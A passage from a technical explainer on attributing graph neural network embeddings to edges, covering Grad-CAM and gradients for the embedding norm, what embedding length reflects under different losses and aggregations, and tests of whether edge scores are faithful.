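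Another experiment compared pixel scores from encoders trained on the digits for four different tasks: reconstructing images, removing noise, filling in missing parts and classifying. The correlations between encoders were only 0.31 to 0.44. The scores thus depend heavily on how the encoder was trained, and an explanation of one encoder's embedding may not apply to another encoder for the same data.

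#### Cosine similarity to the original embedding

Lin and colleagues note that RELAX, an earlier method, uses cosine similarity where Crabbé and van der Schaar use the inner product. Unlike the inner product, cosine similarity to the original embedding reaches its maximum of 1 at the original graph, so all the edge gradients there are 0. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM are therefore useless with this target.

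Integrated gradients still work, because the embedding points in other directions along the path. In the table, they give the second edge 0.033 and the first −0.003. This reverses the inner product's ranking, because the second edge turns the embedding towards its final direction, while the first turns it slightly away once the second is partly present. This ranking is more relevant for someone who compares embeddings by cosine similarity. The scores are small because the edges turn the embedding by only 14 degrees in total.

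### Grad-CAM becomes a projection

Applying Grad-CAM to the norm gives a formula with a simple geometric meaning. Suppose the graph embedding is the sum of the final node vectors, $z = \sum_n h_n$. As with a class score, the gradient is then the same at every node, so $\alpha_k = z_k / \lVert z \rVert$. The score of node $n$ is

$$s_n = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} \cdot h_n\right).$$

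Before the ReLU, a node's score is the projection of its vector onto the graph embedding, meaning the vector's component in the embedding's direction. For example, if three nodes have the vectors $(3, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the graph embedding is again $(4, 1)$, and the nodes' scores are 2.910, 0.970 and 0.243. These scores add up to the embedding's norm, 4.123.

Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, found the same kind of decomposition for images. When a network averages over positions, the similarity between two images splits into one dot product per position, between the vector at that position and the other image's embedding. For an image compared with itself, each position's share is proportional to the projection of its vector onto the image's embedding.

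They also found that, in a face-recognition network, the ten coordinates that contributed most accounted on average for less than 30% of the similarity between two pictures of the same person. Explaining only a few coordinates would have missed most of the similarity, which is an argument for targets that use the whole embedding, as the norm does.

#### Common nodes outrank rare ones

Because the graph embedding is a sum, it mostly points in the direction that most nodes share. Suppose 20 nodes have the vector $(1, 0)$ and one unusual node has the vector $(0, 3)$. The graph embedding is then $(20, 3)$, and each common node scores 0.989 while the unusual one scores only 0.445, although its vector is three times as long. A classifier that detects the unusual node, with $w = (0, 1)$, would give each common node 0 and the unusual one 3.

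The embedding's norm has a serious drawback when the explanation is meant to find a small motif in a large graph. It highlights the motif only if the motif's nodes have long enough vectors, or if those vectors align with the rest of the graph's. Edge gradients have the same limitation with a single linear layer and sum pooling, because each edge's gradient is then the projection of its message onto the graph embedding.

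The ReLU in the formula often has no effect. If the network's last layer ends in a ReLU, no node vector has a negative coordinate, so no projection can be negative. With sum pooling, every node with a non-zero vector then counts towards the norm, because its own vector is part of the sum. By contrast, for a class score with weights of both signs, some nodes could count against the class.

#### Mean and maximum pooling

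Mean pooling divides every gradient by the number of nodes and leaves the ranking unchanged. With maximum pooling, averaging over nodes again makes $\alpha_k$ proportional to $z_k$, so each node's score is proportional to its projection onto the graph embedding.

Grad-CAM can credit nodes that contributed nothing to the norm, just as it can with a class score. In the earlier path a – b – c, the node vectors were $(4, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, so maximum pooling gives $(4, 2)$. The Grad-CAM scores for the norm are 1.34, 0.89 and 0.60. Node b outranks node c, although neither coordinate of the embedding comes from b. Stylianou and colleagues avoid this by assigning each maximum to the position it came from, dividing it equally among tied positions. The same rule would give a, b and c scores of 3.58, 0 and 0.89, which add up to the norm of 4.47.

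### Embeddings with a length of one or zero

Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. The norm is then constant, so its gradients and integrated gradients are all 0. Rounding errors may leave tiny non-zero gradients, and rescaling these to lie between 0 and 1 can produce a convincing but meaningless ranking of edges. Checking the size of the raw gradients before rescaling them helps avoid this mistake.

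The inner product does not solve this problem for plain gradients, because between two vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine similarity, which has zero gradients at the original graph. Integrated gradients of the inner product do give usable scores. One can also take the norm before the division, but this explains a quantity that the encoder discards.

*Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the training loss as the target for an image network whose embeddings have length 1. This loss compares an image with one similar and one dissimilar image. Such a target has useful gradients, but it explains the comparison rather than the embedding by itself.

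One could also try to restore the gradients by treating the norm in the denominator as a constant. *HiLRP* (2026) does this when explaining the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. The method passes relevance backwards through the network while keeping the total the same. Cosine similarity does not change when an embedding gets longer, so the relevance would add up to zero if the norm were not treated as a constant.

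Holding the denominator constant in the cosine similarity with the original embedding changes what the edge gradients measure. In the example, both norms are $\sqrt{17}$, so the target becomes the inner product divided by 17. The gradients become 0.235 and 0.059, in the same four-to-one ratio as before. They are no longer zero because the target again increases when an edge lengthens the embedding, whereas cosine similarity does not depend on the embedding's length.

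The norm has no gradient where the embedding is zero, because it increases at the same rate in every direction from there, like the height of a cone measured from its tip. Depending on the code, the software may return 0 or "not a number" at that point. An embedding can be zero at the baseline if a node's own features do not enter the sum and the network has no constant terms, because a node without edges then receives nothing.

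*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) derives integrated gradients using a reference input whose output is 0. With such a reference, the edge scores for the norm add up to the whole norm, but the path starts at the zero embedding, the one point where the norm has no gradient. If we remove the constant $(3, 0)$ from the example, both gradients are 0.707 everywhere on the path except at the start, and the scores are 0.707 each. Leaving out the starting point is enough to avoid the problem, and evaluating the gradients at the middle or end of each step does this automatically. The squared norm and the inner product have ordinary gradients at zero, so the starting point can be included for them.

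Embeddings close to zero are harder to handle because a small change in the graph can completely change their direction. For example, the norm gradients for $(0.01, 0)$ depend only on the first coordinate, and those for $(0, 0.01)$ only on the second, although the two embeddings are almost the same. Centring makes such cases more likely because it moves a typical embedding towards the origin.

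## What the length of a learned embedding measures

An edge attribution for the norm shows which edges make an embedding longer. This is useful only if longer embeddings differ from shorter ones in a way that matters. Whether they do depends partly on the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and partly on how the network adds up messages and nodes. The second can tie length to the number of connections even before training.

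### Losses that compare directions

Many encoders are trained with contrastive learning. The encoder receives two altered copies of each input, and the loss is low when the copies' embeddings are similar to each other and dissimilar to the embeddings of other inputs. The measure is usually cosine similarity, which does not depend on the embeddings' lengths, so the loss alone does not determine those lengths.

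They are not, according to Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. Take two copies with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ at an angle $\phi$. The gradient of their cosine similarity with respect to $z_i$ is at right angles to $z_i$, and its length is

$$\frac{\sin\phi}{\lVert z_i \rVert}.$$

A step at right angles to a vector lengthens it, by Pythagoras' theorem. Longer vectors get smaller steps, and a step of a given size turns them less. With a learning rate of 0.5 and $z_j$ at right angles to $z_i$, one step takes $z_i = (1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, a turn of 27 degrees, but takes $z_i = (10, 0)$ to $(10, 0.05)$, a turn of 0.3 degrees. For two embeddings of length $\rho$ separated by an angle $\phi$ of less than 90 degrees, one step with learning rate $\gamma$ raises the cosine similarity by less than $2\gamma \sin^2\phi / \rho^2$.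 The cosine similarity of embeddings ten times as long therefore rises about a hundred times more slowly.

Draganov and colleagues tested this on image encoders by dividing all the initial weights by a constant, which makes the embeddings short at the start. They trained the encoders with SimCLR, which pulls copies of the same image together and pushes other images apart, and with SimSiam, which only pulls. The table gives the percentage of images that a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled correctly from the embeddings after 500 passes through the data.

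| Images | SimCLR, usual start | SimCLR, short start | SimSiam, usual start | SimSiam, short start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal class sizes | 56.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
| Flowers, unequal class sizes | 42.6 | 61.6 | 22.5 | 39.9 |

Using smaller initial weights affects more than the length of the embeddings, because the same update is then larger relative to the weights. Multiplying each gradient by the embedding's length is a cleaner test, because it cancels the slowdown without changing the embeddings. With SimCLR, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.9% to 54.0%, but it needed a new learning-rate schedule, and training failed to converge on ImageNet-100 and with SimSiam.

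#### Length and confidence

The same growth might explain why length tracks an encoder's confidence. If an input resembles many others, training updates the embeddings in its region often, and each update lengthens them. Draganov and colleagues simulated four classes, each about half as common as the one before, and the more common classes ended up with longer embeddings.

Real encoders showed the same pattern. After training on CIFAR-10, the embeddings of new CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter than those of the training images, and the embeddings of CIFAR-100 images, which come from a different set of classes, were much shorter. Swapping the two datasets gave the same result. The researchers then sorted embeddings into 20 ranges of length and found that the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier rose steadily with length. About 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and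 they agreed more about the images with longer embeddings.

Nobody has proved a bound connecting an embedding's length to its accuracy, and Draganov and colleagues list this as an open question. In arguing that embeddings grow during training, they treat each one as free to move independently, but a real encoder produces them all with the same weights. With SimSiam, embeddings sometimes shrank during training, even without weight decay (a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero). The link between length and confidence therefore rests on experiments, which are consistent but cover only images.

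If a graph encoder also gives longer embeddings to graphs that resemble much of its training data, a norm attribution shows which edges contribute to that resemblance. These edges may not be the ones that determine the graph's class. For example, an unusual functional group that makes a molecule toxic could well shorten its embedding.

### Losses that depend on length

A graph autoencoder learns node embeddings by predicting links. In the usual version, the predicted probability of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

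$$\sigma(z_i \cdot z_j) = \sigma\big(\lVert z_i \rVert\, \lVert z_j \rVert \cos\theta\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings. Training can raise this probability by turning the embeddings towards each other or, if they are less than 90 degrees apart, by lengthening them. At 60 degrees, two embeddings of length 1 give a probability of 0.62, and two of length 2 give 0.88. At 120 degrees, the same lengthening lowers the probability from 0.38 to 0.12. Longer embeddings thus make the predictions firmer in both directions.

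Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Augmented Graph AutoEncoders for Link Prediction*, found that nodes with more links get longer embeddings. The loss covers every observed link and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs. A node with 20 links appears in 20 linked pairs, but in about as many unlinked pairs as any other node, so training tends to lengthen its embedding more. Liu and colleagues plotted mean length against degree for three citation networks and saw this relation in all three, though they did not report a correlation coefficient. On CiteSeer, nodes with at most two links had embeddings of below-average length.

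They then lengthened the embeddings of poorly connected nodes by adding self-links for these nodes to the training loss. A node's inner product with itself is its squared norm, so predicting a self-link well requires a long embedding. The share of held-out links that ranked in the top 20 against unlinked pairs rose from 59.3% to 70.6% on Cora and from 60.6% to 78.8% on CiteSeer, but only from 27.7% to 29.3% on CoraFull. Some of the gain may have another cause, because a node without links has no positive examples until it gets a self-link.

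For this kind of encoder, the norm of a node's embedding indicates how firmly the encoder predicts the node's links. Edge scores for the norm show which existing connections contribute to this. They don't show which other nodes the node will link to, because that depends on the embedding's direction.

### Where the loss acts in graph encoders

Encoders for whole graphs fit neither case exactly, because their losses usually compare transformed versions of the embeddings. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (You, Chen et al., 2020) introduced GraphCL, which alters each graph twice, for example by dropping nodes or changing edges. *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning* (Suresh, Li et al., 2021) introduced AD-GCL, in which a second network learns to delete the edges the encoder needs least. *InfoGraph* (Sun, Hoffmann et al., 2019) trains a graph's embedding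 to match those of its own nodes better than those of other graphs' nodes, without making altered copies.

| Method | What the loss compares | Similarity | Network between embedding and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCL | Two altered copies of a graph | Cosine | Two layers |
| AD-GCL | A graph and a copy with fewer edges | Cosine | Two layers |
| InfoGraph | A graph and its nodes | Inner product | Three layers, separate for graphs and nodes |
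| Graph autoencoder | Two nodes | Inner product | None |

The extra network in GraphCL and AD-GCL is a projection head. As *Architecture Matters* (2023) explains, researchers remove it after training and use the encoder's own output for other tasks. That output is normally the embedding to be explained, but the loss never compared it directly with anything. Draganov and colleagues measured length after the projection head in SimCLR and after the corresponding last network in SimSiam, because their theory applies to the vectors in the loss. Their results on confidence therefore may not apply to the embedding from a GraphCL encoder, even apart from the difference between images and graphs.

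A projection head made of ReLU layers without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so the cosine loss still doesn't depend on the length of the embedding. With bias terms, the loss can depend on length to some extent. InfoGraph's loss depends on the lengths of the transformed vectors, but its three-layer networks can turn a short embedding into a long vector, or a long embedding into a short one.

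GraphCL alters 20% of a graph by default and trains the projected embeddings of the altered copies to point in similar directions. An encoder trained this way with edge deletions learns to keep that direction nearly unchanged when a few edges are removed, but nothing equivalent keeps the length stable. Edge scores based on the norm may therefore be high for edges that the encoder learned to treat as unimportant.

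### Length before training

The loss often leaves length largely undetermined, so the architecture strongly influences it. Suppose a node has $d$ neighbours whose vectors all have length 1, and the layer only combines these vectors. Their sum has length $d$ if they are identical and $\sqrt{d}$ if they are all at right angles to one another. The table compares the sum with a mean and with the scaling in a graph convolutional network, where for simplicity every neighbour has degree $q$ and the node's own vector is left out.

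| Aggregation | Length, identical neighbours | Length, neighbours at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Mean | 1 | $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Graph convolutional scaling | $\sqrt{d/q}$ | $1/\sqrt{q}$ |

So a long embedding may indicate a well-connected node under sum aggregation and a poorly connected one under mean aggregation. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, observed a similar reversal in node classifiers trained on CiteSeer. With mean aggregation, the representations of low-degree nodes often varied more than those of high-degree nodes, while with graph convolutional scaling they often varied less. (Variance is not the same as length, but averaging over more neighbours reduces both.)

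Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Topology Bias Distort Message Passing?*, tried to turn the tendency into a guarantee for recommender systems, whose graphs link users to the items they chose. They call it norm concentration:

$$\lVert z_v \rVert^2 \ge C\, d_v,$$

where $C$ is the same for every node. The bound assumes graph convolutional scaling without learned matrices or non-linear functions. It also assumes that the final embeddings are an optimal compromise between staying near their initial values and being smooth over the graph. Ji and colleagues split such an embedding into components and keep only the smoothest one, whose size at node $v$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d_v}$.

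The other components can cancel the smooth one, and dropping them is valid only when they don't. For example, if two linked nodes have initial values 2 and −1, and smoothness and the initial values get equal weight, the final values are 1 and 0. The smooth component is 0.5 at both nodes, so the bound implies a squared length of at least 0.25, but the second node's is 0. The bound also holds but gives no information when the constant $C$ is 0, which happens when the initial embeddings, weighted by the square roots of the degrees, sum to zero. Norm concentration is therefore a plausible tendency in such systems, but it has to be checked in each one.

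Pooling affects whole graphs in the same way. If every node has the same vector, sum pooling gives a graph of 100 nodes an embedding ten times as long as a graph of 10 nodes, while mean pooling gives both the same length. Sun and colleagues chose sum pooling for InfoGraph because it can carry information about the size of the graph. That is sensible when the embeddings go to a classifier, but graph size may then account for most of the differences in norm.

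### A hub that outranks a triangle

A small example shows what this does to edge scores. Suppose every node starts with the value 1, and two layers each add the neighbours' values to the node's own. After one layer, node $v$ has the value $1 + d_v$. The second layer passes this value to $v$ itself and to its $d_v$ neighbours, so sum pooling counts it $1 + d_v$ times. The graph's embedding is the single number

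$$f = \sum_v (1 + d_v)^2,$$

which is also its norm. With one weight per undirected edge, shared between the layers, the gradient for the edge between $u$ and $v$ is $2(d_u + d_v + 2)$. It depends only on how many connections the two endpoints have.

In the next example, a bridge connects a hub with eight leaves to one corner of a triangle. The triangle is the motif that an explanation should identify. The hub has degree 9, each leaf has degree 1, and the corners of the triangle have degrees 3, 2 and 2.

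| Edge | Edge gradient | Integrated gradients | Drop in norm on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 28 | 16 | 26 |
| Hub to leaf (eight edges) | 24 | 14 | 22 |
| Triangle, at the bridge (two edges) | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Triangle, far side | 12 | 8 | 10 |

All three measures rank the nine other edges above the triangle's three. Keeping only the three highest-scoring edges, to match the size of the motif, therefore misses the whole triangle. A better attribution method would not help, because the norm measures connectedness and the scores describe the norm correctly, as removing the edges confirms.

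The example's result can also arise in a graph isomorphism network with $\epsilon = 0$, two layers and sum pooling, if its small networks use ReLUs without constant terms and all nodes have the same features. Multiplying the input of such a layer by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For any fixed weights, the graph embedding is therefore $f$ times a vector that is the same for every graph. Unless that vector is zero, the norm ranks the edges exactly as in the table. A cosine loss could not train this network, because all its embeddings point the same way. Constant terms, batch normalisation or differing node features break the exact proportionality, and most practical encoders have at least one of these.

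Training can record a motif in the embedding, but not necessarily in its length. Khanna, Gökmen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines*, attached one of six motifs to a random tree, gave all nodes the same features, and tested how well a simple classifier could identify the motif from the embedding. With the largest trees, embeddings from GraphCL did better than those from an untrained encoder at every dataset size, from 600 to 12,000 graphs. The trained embeddings must therefore contain more usable information about the motif. This does not show that the motif affects the norm, because the classifier can use any direction in the embedding, while the norm combines all directions into one number.

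If the hub example uses mean aggregation instead, with each node averaging its own value and its neighbours' values, every value stays at 1, and so does the norm of the mean-pooled graph embedding. When edge weights are applied before normalisation, the gradient of the norm with respect to every edge weight is then 0. This removes the preference for hubs, but the norm still can't be used to detect the triangle.

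### Rotating and stretching the embedding space

An encoder's embeddings could have had different lengths and been just as useful. A linear classifier can make up for a rescaled coordinate, as we saw earlier, and it can do the same if we multiply every embedding $z$ by any invertible matrix $S$. It only has to change its weights from $w$ to $w' = (S^\top)^{-1} w$, because

$$w' \cdot (Sz) = w \cdot z.$$

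Every score stays the same, so a classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) can make the same predictions as before. The norms also stay the same if $S$ is a rotation, but they change if $S$ stretches an axis.

For example, let graph A have the embedding $(3, 1)$ and graph B the embedding $(1, 2)$. Their norms are 3.2 and 2.2, so A's embedding is longer. A classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ gives them scores of 2 and −1. If we stretch the second axis by a factor of 3, the embeddings become $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$, with norms of 4.2 and 6.1, so B's embedding is now longer. With weights of $(1, -1/3)$, the classifier gives the same scores as before. Stretching an axis can also reverse the ranking of edges within a graph, as it did earlier when one coordinate grew by a factor of 5.

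Regularisation weakens the argument a little. Stretching the second axis allows a smaller weight on it, so a penalty on large weights favours that axis more than before. Many researchers unintentionally remove even this difference. For example, Khanna and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to the same spread before fitting their classifier to a dataset of HIV-related molecules, which cancels any stretching of a single axis.

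In GraphCL and AD-GCL, the first layer of the projection head multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix, which can undo a stretch during training just as a classifier's weights can. Two encoders can therefore have exactly the same training loss but different norms. The initial weights, the optimiser and weight decay influence which of them training produces. In a graph autoencoder, stretching an axis changes the inner products and so the predicted links, which means the loss helps determine the lengths. This is the main reason to trust the norm more in a graph autoencoder than in a contrastive encoder with a projection head.

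### Checks to run before scoring edges

These problems take little work to detect, because the checks need only embeddings and norms. The norms should come from the vector that the attribution will explain, not from the output of a projection head that nobody uses afterwards.

For a node encoder, a sensible first check is the rank correlation between norm and degree. For a graph encoder, it is the correlations between norm and the numbers of nodes and edges. A correlation near 1 means that the norm measures little about a graph beyond its size. If the graph encoder uses sum pooling, one can also divide each norm by the number of nodes to see whether any interesting variation remains.

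The next step is to compute the same norms with an untrained encoder of the same architecture, preferably with several sets of random weights. If the trained and untrained norms rank the graphs almost identically, the norm mostly reflects the architecture. (Randomising the weights can also test whether the edge scores are faithful, which is a separate question.) Two comparisons of classification accuracy show that training does not necessarily make a large difference. Both used graph isomorphism networks, and all figures are percentages.

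| Dataset | Untrained, Suresh and colleagues | GraphCL, Suresh and colleagues | Untrained, Khanna and colleagues | GraphCL, Khanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 87.6 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 86.8 |
| PROTEINS (1,113 proteins) | 69.0 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| NCI1 (4,110 molecules) | 63.0 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (2,000 discussions) | 59.0 | 82.6 | 76.9 | 89.5 |

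In both studies, training made almost no difference on MUTAG but a large difference on the Reddit discussions. Suresh and colleagues also found that the untrained encoder looks considerably better with a non-linear classifier. On the HIV-related molecules, Khanna and colleagues found that GraphCL overtook the untrained encoder only above about 4,000 training graphs, and then led by only about 2 percentage points. These results are accuracies, so they can't replace the comparison of norms, but they suggest that the comparison is most important for small datasets.

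If labels or a classifier are available, one can also test whether length indicates confidence by grouping the embeddings by length and measuring the accuracy in each group, as Draganov and colleagues did. For graphs, this test should compare graphs of similar size. On PROTEINS, Khanna and colleagues reached an accuracy of 71.8% from the number of nodes alone, compared with 59.5% from random vectors. A norm that measured only size would therefore carry information about the labels and could appear to track confidence.

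A strong correlation between the norm and size across graphs doesn't determine which edges will score highest within one graph. Suppose the norm equals the number of nodes, plus 2 if the motif is present. In a dataset with graphs of 10 to 100 nodes, the norm correlates almost perfectly with size. But deleting an edge doesn't change the number of nodes, so only the motif's edges affect the norm, and they would score highest. To check whether edge scores only reflect node degree, one can correlate a few sets of them with the sum of the endpoints' degrees. In the hub example this rank correlation is exactly 1, so counting connections would have given the same ranking without a neural network.

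## Testing whether edge scores are faithful

An edge score is faithful if it reflects what the network's computation depends on. Unfaithful scores can still convince a chemist, for example by highlighting a toxic group in a molecule when the network ignored that group. Researchers mainly use four tests: they remove the top-scored edges, compare the effect with removing other edges, randomise the network's weights, and check the scores against motifs planted in the data. They developed nearly all of these tests for class scores, so the tests need some changes for embeddings.

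### Removing or keeping the top-scored edges

Let $F(G)$ be the target for the full graph and $S$ the set of the $k$ highest-scoring edges. Fidelity is the general name for two measures of how the target changes:

$$\text{necessity} = F(G) - F(G \text{ without } S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(G) - F(\text{only } S).$$

Removing the edges of a good explanation lowers the target a lot, so its necessity is high. Keeping only those edges preserves the target, so its sufficiency value is near zero. Sparsity is the share of edges outside the explanation, so an explanation with 6 of a graph's 30 edges has a sparsity of 0.8.

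Many papers call the two measures Fid+ and Fid−, but their other names vary. Di Mauro and colleagues call Fid+ "necessity", whereas *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for it. Checking the formula is therefore safer than relying on the name.

The two measures can disagree. In the earlier example of two redundant edges, an explanation with only one of them has perfect sufficiency but zero necessity. In the chain of four edges, an explanation with only one of them has full necessity but zero sufficiency. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) combines both measures into a single characterization score. The combined score is convenient for ranking methods, but the separate values are more useful for finding out what went wrong.

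Larger explanations have an advantage in removal tests, so a fair comparison removes the same number of edges for every method. Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their framework because rewarding short explanations can favour those that omit critical features, but sparsity is still useful for matching explanation sizes. Another option is to remove edges in steps and measure the area under the resulting curve, as Di Mauro and colleagues do for the top 10% to 50% of edges.

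#### What counts as removal

As with edge weights, the effect of removing an edge depends on whether the normalisation changes too. Deleting an edge makes the network recompute degrees and attention, while silencing it only sets its message to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent in graph isomorphism networks, which add up messages. In untrained networks on a small graph, the largest difference in a class score between deleting and silencing an edge was 0.61 for a graph convolutional network, 0.72 for an attention network and 0.41 for a network with mean aggregation.

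The choice between deleting edges and silencing them can decide the result of a test on the norm. Suppose a node takes the mean of three neighbours that all have the vector $(2, 0)$. Deleting two of the edges leaves the embedding at $(2, 0)$. Silencing them gives $(0.67, 0)$, because the node still divides by three. The norm falls by two thirds, although the remaining neighbour has the same vector as the silenced ones.

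The result of a faithfulness test can also depend on which output is measured. Di Mauro and colleagues compared two edge rankings on 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. For the class score before the softmax, the rankings' relative performance depended on the type of removal in 10 of the combinations. The count was also 10 for the probability, but one of the 10 combinations was different. Both results came from the same runs of the network, so even two closely related outputs can lead to different conclusions.

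### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they run the network on graphs unlike any in its training data. A molecule with most of its bonds removed is no longer a molecule, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing bonds mattered. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested whether explanations and the graphs left after removing them differ from the original graphs. It used BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset whose graphs each contain one of two motifs. An autoencoder compressed each graph's connections into two numbers, which were plotted as a point. The points for the explanations and for the graphs without them were both clearly separate from those for the original graphs.

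Most researchers have not dealt with this problem. Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency, and by their count only two took unfamiliar graphs into account.

One remedy is to make smaller changes. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes measuring necessity by removing only a random share of the explanation's edges, and sufficiency by keeping the explanation and adding back a random share of the other edges. If the explanation has 10 edges and the rest of the graph has 50, one might remove 1 of the 10, or keep all 10 and restore 45 of the 50. With 90% of the other edges restored, the graphs resembled the originals. However, small removals can miss redundancy. If two of the 10 edges can replace each other, removing one edge at a time never reveals that the prediction depends on having at least one of them.

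Another remedy is to retrain the network on the reduced graphs, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) does, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained network may work differently from the original. Suppose every toxic molecule contains two tell-tale groups, A and B, and the original network uses only A. After we remove A and retrain, the new network learns to use B and is just as accurate. The test would then rate A as unimportant, although the original network depended on it. Retraining measures whether edges carry information that the rest of the graph lacks, rather than whether their scores are faithful to the original network.

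Retraining is even less suitable for embeddings. A retrained encoder can give the same graph an embedding with a different direction and length, so comparing it with the original is meaningless. Removing a few edges is better. Some encoders, such as those trained with GraphCL on edge changes, have also been trained on altered graphs, unlike most classifiers. But those changes were random, so removing the highest-scoring edges may still produce a graph unlike those in training.

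### Comparing with random and degree-based orders

A drop in the target after removing high-scoring edges means little until we know how much removing other edges would lower it. With sum pooling, removing almost any edges may reduce the embedding's norm. The simplest comparison is to remove the same number of edges at random, many times. For a node embedding, the random edges should come only from those close enough to affect it. In Cora, most links are too far from a given document to affect its embedding in a two-layer network, so high-scoring edges would easily beat edges drawn at random from the whole graph.

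Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a score called pertinence in *Measuring What Matters*. They remove edges one by one, first in order of their scores and then in random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the output is strictly lower in score order than in a random order, averaged over the random orders. Suppose an embedding's norm is 8, 6, 5 and 5 after each of four removals in score order, and 9, 6, 6 and 4 in a random order. The norm is lower in score order at the first and third steps, so the pertinence for this pair of orders is 0.5.

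The tie at the second step counts as a failure. A useless ranking therefore scores below 0.5 when ties are common, so a value slightly under 0.5 doesn't show that a method is worse than random. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues use between 30 and 100 random orders, stopping once the average is precise enough, usually after 35 to 40. They normally stop removing edges when the predicted class changes. An embedding norm has no predicted class, so one has to fix the number of removals in advance.

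#### Orders based on the graph alone

A ranking that uses the graph's structure but not the trained network is harder to beat. For the norm, the obvious one ranks edges by the sum of their endpoints' degrees. Personalised PageRank also ignores the trained network, and scores nodes by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node visits them. Amara and colleagues found that it outperformed every explanation method they tested on synthetic benchmarks for node classification, but that gradient methods did better on tasks with more complex graphs.

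Edge scores can be faithful even if they perform no better than a degree ranking. In the example with the hub and the triangle, the norm gradients were faithful but only tied with the degree ranking. Beating the ranking shows that the scores contain information beyond a count of connections.

#### Positive and negative scores

The test has to treat signs the same way the scores do. If the scores are signed, removing the top-ranked edges should lower the target. If they are absolute values, removing some of the top-ranked edges should raise it, so it makes sense to measure the size of the change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based weather models, uses this measure because its models predict quantities such as temperature and have no class score.

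Even then, removing edges one after another can make correct absolute scores look bad. Suppose removing three edges separately changes the norm by 3, −3 and 1, and the effects add up. Removing the first two edges then changes the norm by 0, while removing the first and third changes it by 4. *GNN-VIEW* also includes a test that avoids this problem by removing each input by itself, recording how much the prediction changes, and correlating the changes with the scores. As a control, it correlates the same changes with the size of each input. For a molecule with 30 bonds, the equivalent test on edges takes 30 extra runs of the encoder.

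### How gradient methods rank now

Comparisons of explanation methods have become broader. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) provided an early shared testbed, but Longa and colleagues note that it covered only one architecture. Their own study covered eight architectures and twelve explanation methods.

*Measuring What Matters* is among the largest of these comparisons, with about two million explanations. It covers eight methods on ten tasks, using two-layer graph convolutional and attention networks. The table gives the average pertinence of the methods' edge scores. It leaves out deconvolution, whose results matched those of guided backpropagation.

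| Method | Classifying nodes | Predicting a number for nodes | Classifying edges | Predicting a number for edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
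| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Integrated gradients score highest, but only negligibly higher than input times gradient, and they took roughly 40 times as long on three of the four types of task. On an unweighted graph, input times gradient is the signed edge gradient. Saliency is the absolute value of the same gradient, so its much lower results probably come from discarding the sign. An absolute score ranks edges that strongly lower the output near the top, and removing these edges raises the output, which counts as a failure under pertinence. The table is therefore weak evidence against using absolute scores to measure how strongly an edge affects the output in either direction.

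The ranking of methods also depends on the test. When *GInX-Eval* retrained the network, gradient methods ordered edges poorly, while GNNExplainer did well. Gradients could still be faithful to the original network despite this result, as the example with groups A and B shows. The removal results are more relevant for explaining a particular trained network, and they favour signed gradients and integrated gradients. None of these comparisons used an embedding's norm as the target.

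### Randomising the weights

If scores explain what a network has learned, they should change when we destroy what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced trained weights with random ones and measured how similar the new explanations were to the old. In one version, they started at the output and randomised one more layer at a time until all were random. In another, they randomised only a single layer.

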